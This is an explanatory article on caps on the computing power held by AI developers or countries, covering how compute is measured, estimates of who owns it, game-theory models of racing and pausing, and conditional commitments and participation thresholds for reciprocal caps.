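# Unilateral and reciprocal caps on the computing power of AI developers

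## What a per-entity compute cap is and the ways it can be adopted

A per-entity compute cap limits the computing power that one company, or all the developers in one country together, may hold or use for artificial intelligence. Computing power, or compute, is the processing power used to train AI systems and then run them for users. The most capable systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, so a cap is one way of deliberately slowing development at the frontier, which is called pacing. A pause in training or a delayed release also slows development, but neither limits how many chips anyone has. A company or country that restrains itself may lose some of its lead, meaning the number of months a rival would need to match its present capability. The debate about caps is therefore largely about whether anyone can accept the risk of going first and, if not, how several actors might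 adopt caps together.

### How a cap counts compute

Compute is measured in chips, operations, or operations per second. The operation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Speed multiplied by running time gives the total, so a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s completes 10^21 FLOP in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

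*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the number of operations an actor may perform in a period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own and use. Under the paper's example of 5,000 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP is a trillion FLOP), a company could hold five of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or sixteen of the older A100s. The two caps restrict different work. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, used hardware rated at about 50,000 TFLOP/s but a negligible number of operations, so a hardware cap would have prevented it but a FLOP cap would not.

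Most current estimates of who has how much compute use another unit, the H100-equivalent, defined in *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speed given for an H100 varies, though. Barnett's example implies roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,979 because it counts operations on shorter, 8-bit numbers. At the higher figure, a 5,000 TFLOP/s cap would allow two H100s instead of five, so anyone drafting a cap has to specify the type of number along with the limit.

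Suppose each company had been limited to one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use then at about 1.74 million, so OpenAI would have had to give up about 740,000, more than two-fifths of its total.

A per-entity cap is stricter than a limit on a single training run, which lets a company carry out as many permitted runs as it can pay for. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time, and that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A per-entity cap also differs from a rule on how a company divides its compute between uses. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) quotes a 2026 manifesto in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief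 executive, promised enough compute for AI that improves itself, with "the significant majority" going to people's individual goals. Meta could double its total compute and still keep that promise.

Arguments for caps often cite safety or the concentration of power. Barnett argues that a cap can directly prevent the development of dangerous systems, and may also delay the point at which someone can build one with little compute, since the research that makes training more efficient itself needs chips. The concern about power is that a few companies control the computing hardware on which everyone else's AI depends. Goodman, a law professor, calls control over compute a tool of domination as powerful as secret model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Instead of caps, she proposes rules guaranteeing access, publicly controlled compute, and disclosure of who gets capacity and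 on what terms.

The safety reason for a cap weakens over time if the cap stays at a fixed number. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a developer could do under the same cap what once took nine times as much compute. A cap would also do little to stop that decline. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3, and found that a ceiling of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. His tally covers published experiments and misses failed ones, so the real work used more compute than he counted, but researchers short of chips would probably have found ways to use less. He concludes that caps need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks.

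### Four ways to adopt a cap

An actor can adopt a unilateral cap, which holds whatever its rivals do. A developer that caps itself at one million H100-equivalents, for example, stays there even if a competitor doubles its fleet. How far this sets the developer back depends on how fast its rivals can take advantage of its restraint. They may add chips, or they may catch up with little compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

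Two or more actors can instead adopt reciprocal caps, each accepting a limit in return for limits on the others. These caps need not be equal. The parties might agree on the same ceiling, the same percentage cut, or a fixed ratio between their holdings, and these produce very different results when the parties start with very different amounts of computing power.

A conditional commitment falls between acting alone and making a deal. One actor publicly promises to accept a limit if named others accept it too. It can do this without negotiating, and it gives up no chips until the others accept. The promise's value depends on how clearly it specifies whose acceptance counts, what limit they must accept, and by what date. A promise to slow down "if others do" specifies none of these, so the actor who made it can always say that the condition has not been met.

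The remaining way is a rule with a participation threshold, under which the cap binds no one until a set number of actors, or actors holding a set share of world compute, have joined. Early joiners therefore don't risk being capped alone. Unlike a conditional commitment, a threshold rule doesn't name the parties that must join, unless its drafters also list states or companies whose membership is required.

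Every route except the unilateral one needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into monitoring the chips inspectors already know about, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller amounts of computing power come to matter. They note that Epoch AI's researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company but could place only 15% of the total in identified facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with inspectors and intelligence services could do better, but the result gives some idea of how much an outsider would have to take on trust at the start of a reciprocal cap.

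In all four ways, an actor accepts a limit on itself. A limit that one government places on another country is different, though both may be called caps. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (February 2025) describes how the United States' AI Diffusion Framework capped the advanced chips that each country in its middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import. US limits on chip sales to Chinese firms are also of this kind. The importing countries did not have to agree, and the United States accepted no ceiling on its own compute in return.

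Examples of self-imposed caps are much harder to find. No government or company that has capped its own total compute appears in Barnett, in Koopmanschap and Barten, or in Epoch AI's accounts of the largest developers. The eight international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are only proposals. Some state numerical limits, and two include caps on chip production, which would restrict the world's supply without fixing any one company's share. Meanwhile, the developers have been adding compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

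### Who has the compute

Whose participation in a cap matters depends on who has the chips, and the owners and users are often different companies. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, which leaves about 16 million running at that date. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

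The developers of the leading models hold a smaller share. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what each was using in December 2025 and compares them with the hypothetical one-million limit above.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Under a cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Over |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Over |
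| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Probably over |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Too close to call |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Under |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Epoch AI judges that the five together used less than half of the world's compute, and that OpenAI used 10–15%. The estimates are so uncertain that an outsider relying on them could not say with confidence whether Anthropic or Meta was breaking a one-million limit.

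A cap could apply to the chips a developer owns or to the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, so a cap on ownership would barely limit them, while Google would have to count chips that it rents out to Anthropic. A cap on use would limit the developers, but checking it would require the cloud companies' records. It would also have to specify whether a developer's total includes cases such as Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI excludes that hosting from OpenAI's total, and including it could raise the total by up to about a quarter.

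An agreement among only the five developers would therefore have left out most of the world's operating compute. Much of that compute runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves smaller model makers, and its owners could rent some of it to a newcomer that had not signed. The developers' share may grow quickly, however. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total, their share doubles in two and a half years.

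The imbalance between countries is greater, though its size depends on how compute is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by where they end up instead of who owns them, and gives the United States 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes the compute Chinese firms access remotely through the cloud and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is some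 14% of the world total, and it is the most useful of these estimates for judging what Chinese developers can do.

The unit of the cap also matters. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, nearly twice its share of computing power, because Chinese firms rely more on less powerful chips. A cap on the number of chips would therefore restrict China more, relative to what its chips can do, than a cap on FLOP/s.

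Given these figures, the form of a reciprocal cap would be contentious. The five American companies alone owned around 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A common ceiling of 3 million per country would have required them to give up nearly four-fifths of that, while China, by ChinaTalk's central estimate, could have kept adding chips. An equal percentage cut would have preserved an American advantage of roughly five to one by the same estimate, and a larger one by Epoch AI's ownership figures.

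A participation threshold raises the same problem. If a cap took effect once its members held 70% of world compute, the five American companies could bring it into force without any Chinese developer, and it could not take effect unless at least some of them joined. A threshold that counted countries would give China more weight, but states with hardly any chips could also meet it. Other governments have limited direct control over compute. The "sovereign AI" projects they support made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of these projects.

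Any threshold written in absolute numbers would quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The American share has also been rising, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 reportedly went to the United States.

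## When capping alone is a losing move: the game-theory models

When a developer caps its compute first, the result depends on what its rivals do next, and each rival faces the same choice. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Even a very small game shows why a unilateral cap can be a mistake in some circumstances and sensible in others.

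### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100. Each chooses whether to cap its compute without knowing the other's choice. If they make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one caps, the uncapped developer takes 80 and the capped one takes 20. Competition also brings a risk of disaster, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. The chance of a disaster is 30% if neither caps, 20% if one does and 5% if both do. A disaster destroys the prize and causes each developer a further loss, L. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

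A's expected payoff is the amount it would get on average. If both developers cap, A has a 95% chance of gaining 50 and a 5% chance of losing L, so its expected payoff is 47.5 − 0.05L. The table shows the same calculation for every outcome, with results for three values of L.

| A | B | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | L = 50 | L = 150 | L = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps | Caps | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05L | 45 | 40 | 35 |
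| Caps | Doesn't cap | 20% | 16 − 0.2L | 6 | −14 | −34 |
| Doesn't cap | Caps | 20% | 64 − 0.2L | 54 | 34 | 14 |
| Doesn't cap | Doesn't cap | 30% | 35 − 0.3L | 20 | −10 | −40 |

If A expects B to cap, capping too lowers A's expected prize by 16.5 (from 64 to 47.5) and its chance of losing L by 15 percentage points. Capping is therefore better only if 0.15L is more than 16.5, that is, if L is above 110. If A expects B not to cap, capping lowers A's expected prize by 19 and its chance of losing L by 10 points, so capping is better only if L is above 190.

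When L is below 110, each developer does better by not capping, whatever the other does. Yet both would do better if both capped than if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 50, if B caps, A gets 45 by capping and 54 by not capping. If B doesn't cap, A gets 6 by capping and 20 by not capping. B faces the same choice, so neither caps and each gets 20, when each would have got 45 if both had capped. Trust doesn't solve this, because a developer certain that its rival would cap would still gain by not capping.

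When L is between 110 and 190, each developer wants to cap if the other does and not otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The obstacle to capping is doubt about whether the other developer will cap. At L = 150, A should cap if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B will. That threshold is 82% at L = 120 and 9% at L = 180. A conditional commitment suits this case well because a developer that promises to cap if its rival does will want to keep the promise once the rival has capped.

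When L is above 190, each developer should cap whatever the other does. A developer that caps alone still loses, but it would lose more by racing too. At L = 250, A gets −34 if it caps alone, while B gets 14. If both race, A gets −40.

### Why people who agree about the race disagree about going first

People who agree on the prize and the 80/20 split can still disagree about a unilateral cap because they assign different values to L. A company can lose no more than it owns, while a government may count the harm to its whole population, so the same disaster can put a company's L below 110 and a government's above 190. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly argue that companies may give too little weight to a catastrophe if their ability to pay limits what it can cost them.

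People also disagree about the odds of disaster. A sceptic might think each of the three probabilities is a tenth as large (3%, 2% and 0.5%). The sceptic would then match a rival's cap only if L is above 1,910, and cap alone only if L is above 2,890. If L were 250, someone using the original odds would cap alone, while the sceptic would stay uncapped even if certain that the rival would cap. The sceptic is then in a prisoner's dilemma, because on the sceptic's odds each developer would get 48.5 if both capped and 41 if neither did.

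The choice also depends on how much a lone cap lowers the risk. Suppose that it lowers the chance of disaster only from 30% to 28%, because the uncapped rival goes on to build the dangerous system anyway. Capping alone then makes sense only if L is above 1,030, but matching a rival's cap makes sense once L passes 44. Someone with this view can consistently support a joint cap and strongly oppose going first. Now suppose that a lone cap lowers the risk to 10%. If L is between 85 and 490, each developer prefers to cap when the other doesn't and to stay uncapped when the other does. This is a game of chicken, in which each developer wants at least one of them to cap but prefers that the other do it.

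The answer depends heavily on how much of the prize a lone capper loses. If the uncapped developer took 60 of the prize instead of 80, matching a cap would make sense above about 3 and capping alone above 30. The size of that loss is an empirical question, and estimates differ.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, give the general rule behind these calculations. A player should cooperate when it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. They identify five changes that make cooperation more likely. At L = 150 in the table, these would be a higher chance that B caps, a payoff above 40 when both cap, a payoff above −14 for capping alone, a payoff below 34 for exploiting a rival's cap, and a payoff below −10 when nobody caps. A policy can make any one of these changes. For example,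 a fine for breaking an agreement lowers the 34.

They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing. This is somewhat different from a compute cap, because a company could do it with any number of chips. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they cite research suggesting that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers. If that were true of AI, a company that capped first would lose little. The simplification they question most is that each company either cooperates or doesn't. Real companies cooperate to different degrees, may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and may misread what a rival is doing.

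### Models of a single race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

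Armstrong and colleagues model n teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They find that each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much skill counts relative to cutting corners on safety. Greater enmity raises the risk because cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, which is worth more to a team that dislikes its rivals. More teams also raise the risk because each team will probably lose anyway, so it matters less to each that cutting safety would make its own victory more dangerous. A higher μ lowers the risk because cutting safety does less to help a team win.

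They repeat the analysis for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

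More information usually makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But if enmity is low and skill counts for little, it is safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams can reduce the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

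For judging caps, the weakest part of the model is that it sets the value of a disaster at 0. Like setting L at zero in the two-developer game, this leaves out the cases where fear of a disaster outweighs the wish to win. A team in this model would rather risk a catastrophe than lose safely to a bitter enemy, so it isn't surprising that the teams race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be any multiple of the value of a safe win. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, and how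 uncertain the states are about what building superintelligence would take.

Their formulas produce two thresholds, like the 110 and 190 above. When two states are equally capable, uncertainty is low, and the winner takes everything, each state will match a pause if C is above about 1.6 and will pause alone if C is above about 8.9. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to bring victory. They also fall when the winner's advantage is smaller.

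The symmetrical game leaves out cases where one state leads. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause even though the laggard will keep racing. The leader will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe, while the laggard's best hope is to cut corners. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. A state with a large lead could therefore be right to cap itself even if its rival doesn't reciprocate.

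That result depends on the model's odd assumption that a paused state can still win. In the 88% example, the leader keeps a 62% chance of building superintelligence first after it pauses. A state that stopped completely would have no chance, so the model describes a slowdown, such as a compute cap or pacing, better than the moratorium the paper discusses. The assumption that a pause removes all risk is also generous. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states would in reality make a series of moves instead of one choice.

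They also argue that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control, C, as great, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, a US executive order on sharing safety tests, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the creation of government safety institutes. None of those government actions limited anyone's development, so they are weak evidence that any leader puts C above a threshold. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

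*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 article by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support their findings that racing is most tempting when states are nearly tied and that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier. They also cite Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is already an assurance game because war between great powers or a loss of control would hurt every participant.

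### A model in which firms can change speed

The recent work closest to the present debate, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate below full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under pacing, firms level with each other advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and a firm in front may slow down to let the other catch up. The model covers limits on speed and doesn't include compute.

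Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. Which ones exist depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the danger is high the firms can sustain pacing but not permanent racing. This matches the pattern in the two-developer game, except that the high-danger result is weaker, because it shows only that a leader facing a rival that always races would gain by slowing down briefly before racing again. That is much less than a permanent unilateral cap.

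One of their numerical examples falls in the intermediate range. Two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profit rate if both pace for ever, and about 0.345 if both race. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, against 0.345 if it races throughout. Both firms would be about 16% better off pacing together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. The loss from slowing is small here, under 2%, because the firm goes back to racing. A firm that stayed capped while its rival raced would do worse.

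Faster progress on safety, a higher risk of disaster, and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. If safety is already far behind, however, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too long a period of danger. In this model, then, firms that leave restraint until very late may find that it is no longer in their interest.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A bigger problem in applying the model to caps is its assumption that safety and capability advance independently. In the model, progress in AI doesn't speed up further progress, and slowing down frees no resources for safety research. A fixed compute cap also wouldn't hold the pace of progress steady, since the same chips support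 faster progress as training methods improve.

### Whether repeated play makes caps stable

A common reply to the prisoner's dilemma is that developers buy chips and train models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. Askell and colleagues argue that repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because players can build trust early and have a reason not to provoke retaliation.

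In the two-developer game with L at 50, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers play repeatedly, each valuing the next round at 80% of the present one, and, for simplicity, that a disaster reduces payoffs but doesn't end the series. Each promises to cap until either one breaks the promise, and says it will never cap after that. Keeping the promise gives a developer 45 in every round, worth 225 in total today. Breaking it gives 54 once and 20 in every later round, worth 134. Both developers therefore keep the promise, although neither would cap in a single round. The threat is believable because, once one developer has broken the deal, racing is the other's best response. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, provided that the risk isn't so high that racing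 stops being a credible punishment.

The rival has to see a breach soon enough to respond. In the example, keeping the promise is still better if a breach stays hidden for five rounds, but breaking it is slightly better if the breach stays hidden for six, because the cheater collects 54 in each of those six rounds before the punishment starts. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for models that firms build in secret before release. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the gap between building and releasing a model is short enough. During a longer gap, a firm can race unseen and gain a lead that its rival's later response doesn't remove. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the gap.

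Slow detection can also prevent developers that want to stop from doing so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each choose when to halt development for good. In one example, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two competing firms could go as far as about 3.5. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that higher limit. A firm can safely stop first there because its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If detection is too slow, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain.

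The outcome also depends on trust when each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Low trust leads to an endless race, while middling trust can lead to either an early stop or an endless race. Better monitoring can even do harm at middling levels of trust, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may prefer to wait for it instead of stopping first. These results assume that a firm can't restart once it has stopped. A developer can lift its own cap whenever it likes, so a rival learns less from a cap than from an irreversible halt.

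Visibility can help in a repeated game because players can use the information to punish a breach, as well as to decide how much risk to take. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and never respond to each other, so they can use it only to decide how much risk to take. A cap agreement that required developers to report their chips would have both effects, and the balance would depend on how quickly the parties could act on a breach.

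Compute may be easier to monitor than progress in the laboratory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Checking what known chips are doing, such as whether they are being used for a large training run, is much harder, and most of the methods they review need years of further research. This favours a hardware cap over a FLOP cap in repeated play, because a chip count gives rivals something definite to respond to. The small share of the world's chips that outside researchers have been able to locate suggests that hidden chips remain a problem.

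A decisive early lead would break the arrangement even if rivals saw the breach at once. In the repeated game, the punishment works because both developers return to an even race. If a single round of cheating instead gave the cheat 90% of the prize in every later round, it would get 48 per round with neither developer capped (a 70% chance of 90, less a 30% chance of losing 50). That is more than the 45 it would get by keeping to the cap, so no threat to race could deter it, however patient it was. With 80% of the prize instead, the cheat would get 41 in each later round, and developers who valued the next round at 80% of the present one would still keep to the cap.

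How realistic such a lead is depends on how AI develops. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played only once, since an early advantage could grow before anyone could respond. They regard a race with a definite finish line as speculative, and describe another possibility in which companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Repeated play is more likely to support caps in that kind of competition, because a developer that cheats must still face its rivals afterwards.

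## Conditional commitments and caps that start once enough actors join

Repeated play can keep a cap in place once developers have adopted it, but one of them still has to go first. A conditional commitment lets a developer offer a cap without the risk of being the only one capped. In the two-developer game with L at 50, a developer that capped alone got 6 while its rival got 54. If both have made binding promises of the form "I will if you will", either both cap and get 45 each, or neither does and each gets 20.

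Someone has to enforce the promises at L = 50, because each developer could still gain 9 by breaking its promise after the other had capped. Enforcement is unnecessary at L = 150, where the developers are in an assurance game.

Sincere promises can fail because of careless wording. If developer A promises to cap its computing power once developer B has done so, and B makes the same promise to A, neither cap ever starts. Each promise has to depend on the other developer's acceptance, and both caps have to start on the same date.

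The economist Schelling (1973) analysed many situations of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The title refers to hockey players who thought it foolish to play without helmets but did so because the others did. One player said that everyone would wear a helmet if the league required it. Schelling listed the remedies as coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or "some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's".

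### What a workable promise specifies

A promise that others can act on might read: "We will use no more than one million H100-equivalents from January 2028 if the four developers named below sign the same undertaking by June 2027 and the agreed auditor confirms their totals. If any signature is missing, this offer lapses. If all five sign, the cap lasts three years." The details are invented, but each one settles a question that a looser promise would leave open.

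A conditional cap is clearer if it names the actors who must join before it starts, because a phrase such as "all leading developers" would invite an argument whenever a new company appeared. The list may need to include states as well as developers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats every state that hosts large-scale AI compute as a party whose compliance matters, because such a state could misuse the compute itself or rent it to a signatory.

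The promise must also define joining, which could mean announcing support, signing, or getting below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement has to specify which types of chip it tracks. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors, and they don't settle whether those could also be used to break an agreement. If an agreement left out some types of chip, a developer could exploit the omission by moving work to them.

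Someone then has to certify that the condition has been met. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to all of them. A cap on chips would raise the same need. If the companies coordinate privately, they may run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that a promise to pause because of another company's conduct may work like such an agreement. A conditional cap that companies agreed among themselves would probably face a similar difficulty. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law, which is a practical reason to have a government write the rule.

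A conditional commitment needs two end dates, one for the offer and one for the cap. If the offer doesn't expire, rivals could trigger the cap years later, at the worst moment for the developer that made the offer. The cap needs an end date because a restriction also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals to limit development envision an end to the agreement for this reason.

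*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, applies a conditional commitment to a work stoppage by individual researchers rather than to a compute cap. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each leading company signed the same statement. The proposal suggests seven companies, two of them Chinese, but leaves open the values of N and K and whether Western researchers would still take part if the Chinese companies were left out. According to the proposal, researchers should withdraw their pledges if they change employer, and there is probably no risk-free way to check that signatories work where they claim to.

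Conditional commitments differ from if-then commitments, which AI companies have used in their safety policies. If-then commitments take effect when a model gains a specified ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A developer whose model gained that ability would have to act even if no rival did, so the commitment doesn't remove the risk of acting alone.

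Some schemes combine a trigger based on a model's capabilities with a commitment that also binds rival developers. *Coordinated Pausing* discusses how developers could pause together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* examines a version in which developers sign individual agreements with a shared auditor, who tests all their models and notifies the other developers when one fails. Each developer promises to pause certain work if its own model or a rival's fails.

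### Five developers and a threshold

With more than two developers, a rule has to specify how many must join before the caps start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five developers. Each cap gives every developer a benefit of 3, including those that stay uncapped, and imposes a burden of 10 on the developer that adopts it.

| Developers that cap | Payoff to each that caps | Payoff to each that doesn't |
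|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

Without a rule, no developer caps its computing power, because a developer that does gains 3 from its own restraint and loses 10, whatever the others do. A rule that took effect with three signatories wouldn't help, because each of them would have a net loss of 1.

Now suppose the rule takes effect once four developers sign. If exactly four sign, each gets 2, and none wants to withdraw, because the rule would end and it would get 0. The fifth stays out because that gets it 12, while signing would get it only 5. Every developer would like to be the one that stays out, so they may fail to agree on which one it will be. If they have to decide separately and none has a special claim to stay out, the balanced strategy is for each to sign with a probability of about 53%. At least four then sign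 only 23% of the time, and each developer gets about 1 on average.

If the rule binds only once all five developers sign, no one can free-ride. Once the other four have signed, the last developer gets 5 by signing and 0 by refusing. But any developer can block the rule. Suppose one of them gave up 20 by capping instead of 10. It would get −5 if the rule took effect, so it would refuse, and the other four would each miss out on a gain of 5. They could persuade it to sign by giving it a little over 5 in total. Mistakes can also block a unanimous rule. If each developer had an independent 90% chance of signing, all five would sign 59% of the time, while at least four would sign 92% of the time.

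Under both thresholds, "nobody signs" is also a stable outcome. A developer that expects no other signatures gets 0 whether or not it signs, so even a small cost of signing is enough to deter it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this with a town that must build a dike before a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. This is an assurance contract, in which no one has to contribute unless enough others do. Every resident would be better off if all agreed, but a resident who expects even one neighbour to refuse gains nothing by agreeing. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million stable outcomes for 25 residents, and they build the dike in only one.

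### Why agreements that enforce themselves may be small

Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. In the example, k is four. Those four developers are better off than if nobody had capped, though they may resent the developer outside the group, which does even better.

Companies could ask a court or regulator to hold them to an agreement, but countries have no equivalent. Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses two models in which countries have to enforce an agreement themselves. In both, when many countries share the resource, such agreements achieve little beyond what countries would do without them. A standard test of stability in this literature is that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

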